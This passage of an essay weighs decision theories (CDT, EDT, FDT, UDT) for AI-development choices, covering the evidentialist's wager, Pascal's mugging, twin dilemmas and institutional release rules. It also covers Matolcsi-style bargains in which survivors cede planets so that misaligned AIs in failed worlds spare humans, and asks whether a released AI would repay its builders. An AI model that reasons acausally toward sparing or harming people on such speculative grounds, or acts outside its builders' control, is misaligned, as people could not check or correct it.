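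The published results also don't show whether an AI would follow FDT when both EDT and CDT disagree with it, which is the disposition that matters most for gratitude and for the basilisk. In all 102 of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 thought that FDT agreed with either EDT or CDT. An AI that repays its builders after they have released it has to act like the traveller who pays her driver once she is safe in the city, even though both EDT and CDT recommend keeping the money.

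## Which decision theory suits choices that risk extinction

People have to decide whether to build advanced AI before they have settled which decision theory they should follow. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure between CDT and EDT should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct, because far more is at stake if EDT is right.

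### The evidentialist's wager

Their main example is Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. The first box certainly holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second holds ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If CDT is right, she saves one more life by taking both boxes. If EDT is right, the expected number of lives saved is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 if she takes only the second box and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 if she takes both, a difference of 8.8. With 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT, she weights each theory's advantage by her credence in it. This gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for taking both boxes and 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 for taking only the second, so she takes both.

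If agents elsewhere face the same choice and tend to choose as she does, the stakes under EDT grow with each linked agent. The stakes under CDT stay the same, because she can't cause any of them to do anything. If her taking one box raises the probability that each of the others does so by one percentage point, about 1,025 of them are enough to change the answer. In a simpler case, with 1,000 perfectly linked agents and choices that each matter by 1 unit on either theory, a 1% credence in EDT counts for 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and a 99% credence in CDT counts for 0.99.

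The argument assumes that someone who is unsure between theories should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. This fits some strong intuitions. If the certain box held only a stick of gum and the other might hold a million doses, few people would risk the million for the gum, even if they leaned towards CDT. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that would settle the debate. Under either theory alone, the agent should save her $5 and choose straight away, which seems reckless with lives at stake. But a person who hedges needs a theory of how to hedge, and she may be unsure of that one too, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues have no solution to this regress, and they accept that whether people should hedge at all is an open question.

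Hedging also requires a common scale. The case for the wager is stronger here, because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved is worth the same on both. The common scale does not always favour EDT. Suppose one box holds $10,000 for charity, the other may hold $20,000, and the agent has an evil twin who always chooses as she does. The twin's boxes hold half as much, and he spends the money undoing her good work. The stakes are still $10,000 under CDT but only $4,800 under EDT, half of what they would be without the twin.

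### When the wager changes a decision to deploy

Links between agents' decisions can raise the stakes without changing which choice is best. Suppose 1,000 developers in sealed-off worlds face the same decision, and each one's AI can affect only her own world. If deploying is better than waiting by 5 points in each world, an altruist who follows EDT counts a difference of 5,000 points instead of 5, but she deploys in both cases.

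The wager matters only where the theories disagree about what to do, as they did when a second civilization's AI threatened to take 10 points from the developer's side. CDT favoured deploying by 5, while EDT, with a dependence of 0.8, favoured waiting by 3. If there are *N* such civilizations, EDT favours waiting by 8*N* − 5, and a developer who hedges should wait if her credence in EDT is above 5/(8*N*):

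| Linked civilizations that can harm her side | EDT's margin for waiting | Credence in EDT needed to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 75 | 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 7,995 | 0.0625% |

With a thousand civilizations, her view of EDT hardly matters. Her decision depends on how many civilizations there are, what they could do to her side, and how closely their choices follow hers, and she knows very little about any of these. With the compromises that ECL recommends, she may not know which choice EDT favors, because weaker correlations with agents who have different values can turn a large gain into a large loss. The wager gives both possibilities more weight than anything she can cause, but it doesn't help her choose between them.

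### Tiny credences and infinite worlds

In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. An agent who always maximises expected value therefore seems open to exploitation by anyone who promises a large enough reward.

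Informed people disagree about decision theory, so it would be odd to be more than 99% sure of CDT. A wager that rests on a 1% credence in EDT and 1,000 agents therefore uses a reasonable credence. But the same reasoning works for much smaller ones. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. If each of those people faced a similar choice, and each choice had a dependence of 0.01 with the agent's, a credence in EDT of one in a hundred trillion would be enough for the wager to work. No argument against EDT could realistically make anyone that confident it is false. The agent could disregard probabilities below some limit, or cap how much any outcome can matter, but then she would sometimes ignore real chances of saving a great many people.

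She could also give EDT no credence at all. *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence* recommends this because an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even though the letter doesn't show whether paying will help. One reader replied that this standard might leave no theory with any credence.

Skalse (2021) supports that worry in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*. For any given theory, an agent chooses between two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if the theory forbids taking it, and is empty if the theory allows it. If the theory forbids taking the opaque box, an agent who obeys gets $1,000 and one who disobeys gets $2,000. If the theory tells her to take the opaque box, an agent who obeys gets nothing. Whoever fills the boxes only has to calculate what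 the theory recommends, not predict what the agent will do. Skalse notes that a defender could deny that the obedient and disobedient agents face the same problem, since each knows something different about what she will do, but that this would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem.

Some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what the decision-maker does, and others may reason as she does but want the reverse of what she wants. If there are enough of them, even EDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues expect agents who choose as she does and share her values to be more common, and say an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. But knowing that the balance is probably not exact doesn't help her if she can't tell which kind is more common. If she thinks her choice is equally likely to be evidence of a million lives saved and of a million lost,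 the expected total is zero. She has a little reason for optimism, because the one agent she knows to reason exactly as she does, namely herself, also has her values.

An infinite universe makes these problems harder. It would contain infinitely many copies of her, so any credence in EDT above zero would be enough for the wager. But infinitely many people get the cure whether each copy saves ten lives or one, so it is unclear why saving ten is better. MacAskill and colleagues suggest drawing larger and larger regions around the agent and preferring the act with the higher expected value in every region beyond some size. This supports the wager if ordinary links outnumber negative ones in all the large regions. However, moving the same people to different places can reverse the verdict, even if no one's life gets better or worse. Rules that avoid this cannot compare many infinite worlds, so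 MacAskill and colleagues limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid leaving so many worlds incomparable.

### Twins and causes

The wager is a reason to give EDT weight, but it does not show that EDT is correct. The best argument against CDT uses a stricter version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. A deterministic AI and a perfect copy of it are in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. As in the ordinary version, a CDT agent defects by taking the $1,000.

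The AI and its copy can't make different choices. If one writes a word on the whiteboard in its room, the same word appears on the other's whiteboard, even if it tries to make the boards differ. Suppose the AI starts out thinking that its copy has a 1% chance of sending the $1,000,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT), taking the $1,000 is then worth $11,000 and sending the million is worth $10,000. But an AI that understands its situation should expect to receive $1,000,000 if it sends the money, so under CDT it chooses using a number it knows is wrong.

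*On Functional Decision Theory* calls the advice to cooperate in such cases insane. Schwarz thinks a designer who wants cooperation should build a CDT agent that cares about others. If each twin cares about the other's losses as much as its own, cooperating is best whatever the other does. This is a good answer for most public decisions, since an official who cares about foreigners doesn't need a theory of how decisions are linked to avoid harming them. But it doesn't explain why two selfish twins should settle for $1,000 each.

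The twin example shows that a link between two choices can matter even when neither causes the other, and it would still show this if the copies were slightly imperfect. It is weaker support for claims about civilizations, because a developer here and one in a distant galaxy have different brains, histories and evidence, and nobody can check whether their choices match.

Another argument for CDT doesn't involve Newcomb's problem. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) argues that EDT can't represent a situation in which the best act is one that has no influence on the outcome. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovering untreated, and every available drug would lower it to 50%. A doctor who follows CDT can say that doing nothing has no effect and is best. Under EDT, an act has no influence on recovery only if the chance of recovery given that act equals the average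 across all the doctor's options, so such an act can't be better than every alternative. A doctor who follows EDT would still withhold the drugs, because 90% is more than 50%. Vassend objects to her reasons, which he thinks a full theory of rational action should also get right.

### Managing the news

Critics accuse EDT of managing the news, or choosing acts because they are good signs, which could be dangerous in AI development. Suppose that 90% of developers who deployed in the past had aligned AIs, compared with 60% of those who waited, because developers with good test results went ahead. A careless EDT developer might treat her own decision to deploy as evidence that her AI is safe, and value deploying at 90. But if she has already seen her test results and they imply a 0.7 chance of alignment, deciding to deploy gives her no further evidence about it. Deploying is therefore worth 70,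 and she should wait.

A careful EDT agent avoids the simplest versions of the mistake if she has noticed everything that influences her choice. The blackmail letter is a harder case. She could know her own mind perfectly and still pay, since the letter arrives only if she pays or the scandal is real. If the blackmailer tried this every day, she would keep receiving letters because she kept paying.

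### Paying when the loss is certain

Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to avoid the mistakes of both older theories, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in a philosophy journal. Its critics think its own mistakes are worse. Schwarz considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows that nobody will ever blackmail her again. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands, but Schwarz objects that she has already received one.

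In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill, who also came up with the wager's central argument, describes an agent who must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, which makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right box. She can see the bomb, and she is the last person in the universe. Under FDT, she should take the left box, because if her reasoning led her to do so, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there. MacAskill objects that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

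The decision theorist Abram Demski replied that an updateless agent should judge her policy by the probabilities she had before the predictor acted. By those probabilities, a policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and kills her once in 10²⁴ cases, so it is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to make this easier to accept by describing an agent who resolves, once, to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. She can then take the left box because her earlier self would have wanted to commit to it, without believing she can change the past. The essay leaves open whether anyone could do this with her life at stake.

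These replies are more convincing when $100 is at stake than when a civilization's survival is. A policy that occasionally fails can be excellent for an agent who will face many similar problems, but a civilization that dies keeping a commitment won't face any more of them. The policy might still benefit others if the situations in which it succeeds are as real as the one in which it fails, but it benefits nobody if those situations are only possibilities. An AI that refuses every threat could put people in this position if an extortionist misjudged it and then carried out a threat against everyone on Earth.

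FDT also depends on which procedure an agent is running, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every sum that ours shows without one. The two machines compute different things if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive" there. The foreign machine itself is the same in either case, so whether it computes the same thing as ours depends on how people read its display.

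Civilizations raise the same difficulty. Two developers may both "weigh the benefits against the risks", while one follows a committee's rules and the other follows her conscience. In the earlier example, an FDT developer waited if all of a 0.8 dependence came from shared reasoning and deployed if only half of it did. Describing the reasoning broadly or narrowly could therefore reverse the FDT developer's decision, and FDT doesn't yet have a rule for choosing the right description.

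### How far back to go

An updateless agent also has to decide how much of her knowledge to set aside. MacAskill gives the harmless example of someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that her old beliefs don't commit her to avocado, though they might seem to, because even by those beliefs her best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to like. She can act on what she learns, but she doesn't use it to decide which policy was best.

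The harder case is counterfactual mugging, the lost coin-toss bet that Dai used to illustrate UDT. The bet can depend on a digit of pi instead of a coin, so that an agent who hasn't calculated the digit pays $100 if it is odd and wins $10,000 if it is even. Once she learns the digit is odd, she knows it could never have been even. She can see value in paying only if she judges the bet as if she didn't yet know this fact of arithmetic.

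If she may set aside that fact, it is unclear how far back she should go. She could go back to what she believed last week, to a childhood religion she has since rejected, or to an imaginary point at which she didn't know what kind of creature she would be. The best policy can differ between these positions. Perhaps nobody has ever been in the position that a particular argument requires, knowing the predictor's rules but not the digit. The further back she goes, the more parties she may have to bargain with, and the less she can say about what they want.

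### Worlds already lost

Survivors of the transition to advanced AI would face much the same choice. Suppose alignment has succeeded, and they must decide whether to give planets to AIs in simulations so that AIs in failed worlds spare the humans there, as Matolcsi proposed. Success is worth 100 to them, giving up the planets reduces that by 0.001, and being spared in a failed world would be worth 30. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, and the AIs predict survivors reliably, a policy of giving planets was worth 0.5 × 99.999 + 0.5 × 30, or almost 65. A policy of giving nothing was worth 50. But the survivors already know that alignment succeeded, so giving planets now would only make their own world worse off.

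| Survivors who follow | Care only about their own world | Also care about people in failed worlds |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Keep the planets | Keep the planets |
| EDT | Keep the planets | Pay if doing so is good enough evidence that AIs there spared people |
| UDT | Pay if they judge from before they knew they would survive | Pay if AIs there can predict them well enough |

A CDT survivor might still honour the promise because she values keeping her word or suspects that someone is testing her in a simulation. A CDT developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can also favour making the promise, since an AI in her own world might read it and hesitate.

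If the survivors discover that alignment was easy and succeeded everywhere, there are no failed worlds and nobody to rescue. An EDT survivor then stops giving up planets. A UDT survivor continues only if she sets aside what she has learned about alignment, as she would set aside the digit of pi, and she would be giving up planets for people who never existed. Whether this trade is a form of insurance or a waste therefore depends on how much of her knowledge an agent should set aside when she chooses.

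### Whether any theory is correct

Dai himself has become less confident in UDT. In 2023, he wrote that he wasn't sure it was even on the right track, and that work on it had uncovered new puzzles without settling the old ones. One puzzle is that a few CDT agents hidden in a population of UDT agents can do better than the UDT agents when they all play prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Suppose 90% follow UDT and cooperate, and the payoffs are the textbook ones of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. A UDT agent then expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a CDT agent expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Another puzzle is that people can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should work out which other agents' reasoning is linked to theirs.

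Defenders of FDT say that agents who follow it earn the most in fair problems, where the payoff depends on what an agent does and not on which theory she holds. Readers made this reply to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), which imagines a government that tortures people for believing in FDT. Such a government could also torture people for believing in CDT, so the example gives little reason to prefer either theory. Skalse's boxes are a harder case for FDT, because they hold the same amounts whoever opens them.

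Perhaps no decision theory is uniquely correct. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that "better" has several meanings, which favour different answers. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes would always earn more if a miracle could override the agent's programming after the prediction. If we ask which actual agents end up richer, those who take one box do. If we ask how to program an AI, the answer depends on what it will encounter. On this view, arguing about the true decision theory is like arguing about the best programming language. A commenter instead compared the subject to chemistry before the discovery of the elements, when several crude ways of classifying materials were useful and a much better one was still to come.

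Anti-realism about decision theory would weaken the wager. If there is no fact about whether EDT is correct, there is nothing for a developer to have 1% credence in. She could still decide to care about what her choices indicate, but she would not have to multiply that concern by the number of agents in the universe.

### What an institution could use

Developers can avoid most of this by basing their rules for releasing AI models only on the effects of their decisions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would then be responding to something the competitor has visibly done, without treating its own choice as evidence of what others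 will choose.

There is a strong case against basing public decisions on acausal links. If someone claims that a model helps people make weapons, others can test the model, but no test could show that a regulator's choice is correlated with an alien's. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by assuming aliens whose choices would support it. And if a government deployed an AI because of such a link, it couldn't reverse the decision after finding a mistake in the argument.

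Ignoring the links is a bet too, since it assumes that either the dependence or the credence in EDT is zero. Suppose a developer has a 5% credence in EDT and believes there are ten linked civilizations of the kind in the earlier table. She should deploy, because her credence is below the 6.25% threshold. But there is a 5% chance that deploying gives up 75 points, so finding out first which theory is right would be worth up to 3.75 points, three-quarters of what she gains by deploying if CDT is right. This is a reason to fund research that could plausibly answer the question.

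An institution might compromise by treating speculative acausal links as a possible reason to delay an irreversible step, but never as a reason to hasten one. This rule protects against the worst misuse, in which an argument about distant minds persuades someone to release an AI that is unsafe according to ordinary evidence. But the rule favors delay, which has its own risks. People die while they wait for technology that might have saved them, a long delay can become permanent, and Bostrom's cosmic host might want humanity to build superintelligence. The rule makes the most sense for short delays that can end when better evidence arrives.

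Institutions can also get some of the benefits of acausal reasoning by ordinary means. MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess policies and dispositions as well as single acts. A government might do best by being known to refuse extortion, even if giving in would be better in a given case, so it has a causal reason to adopt the policy publicly before anyone threatens it. Companies and governments on Earth can also negotiate a pause, inspect each other's laboratories and make their own restraint depend on what the inspectors find, so they don't have to guess whether their rivals reason as they do.
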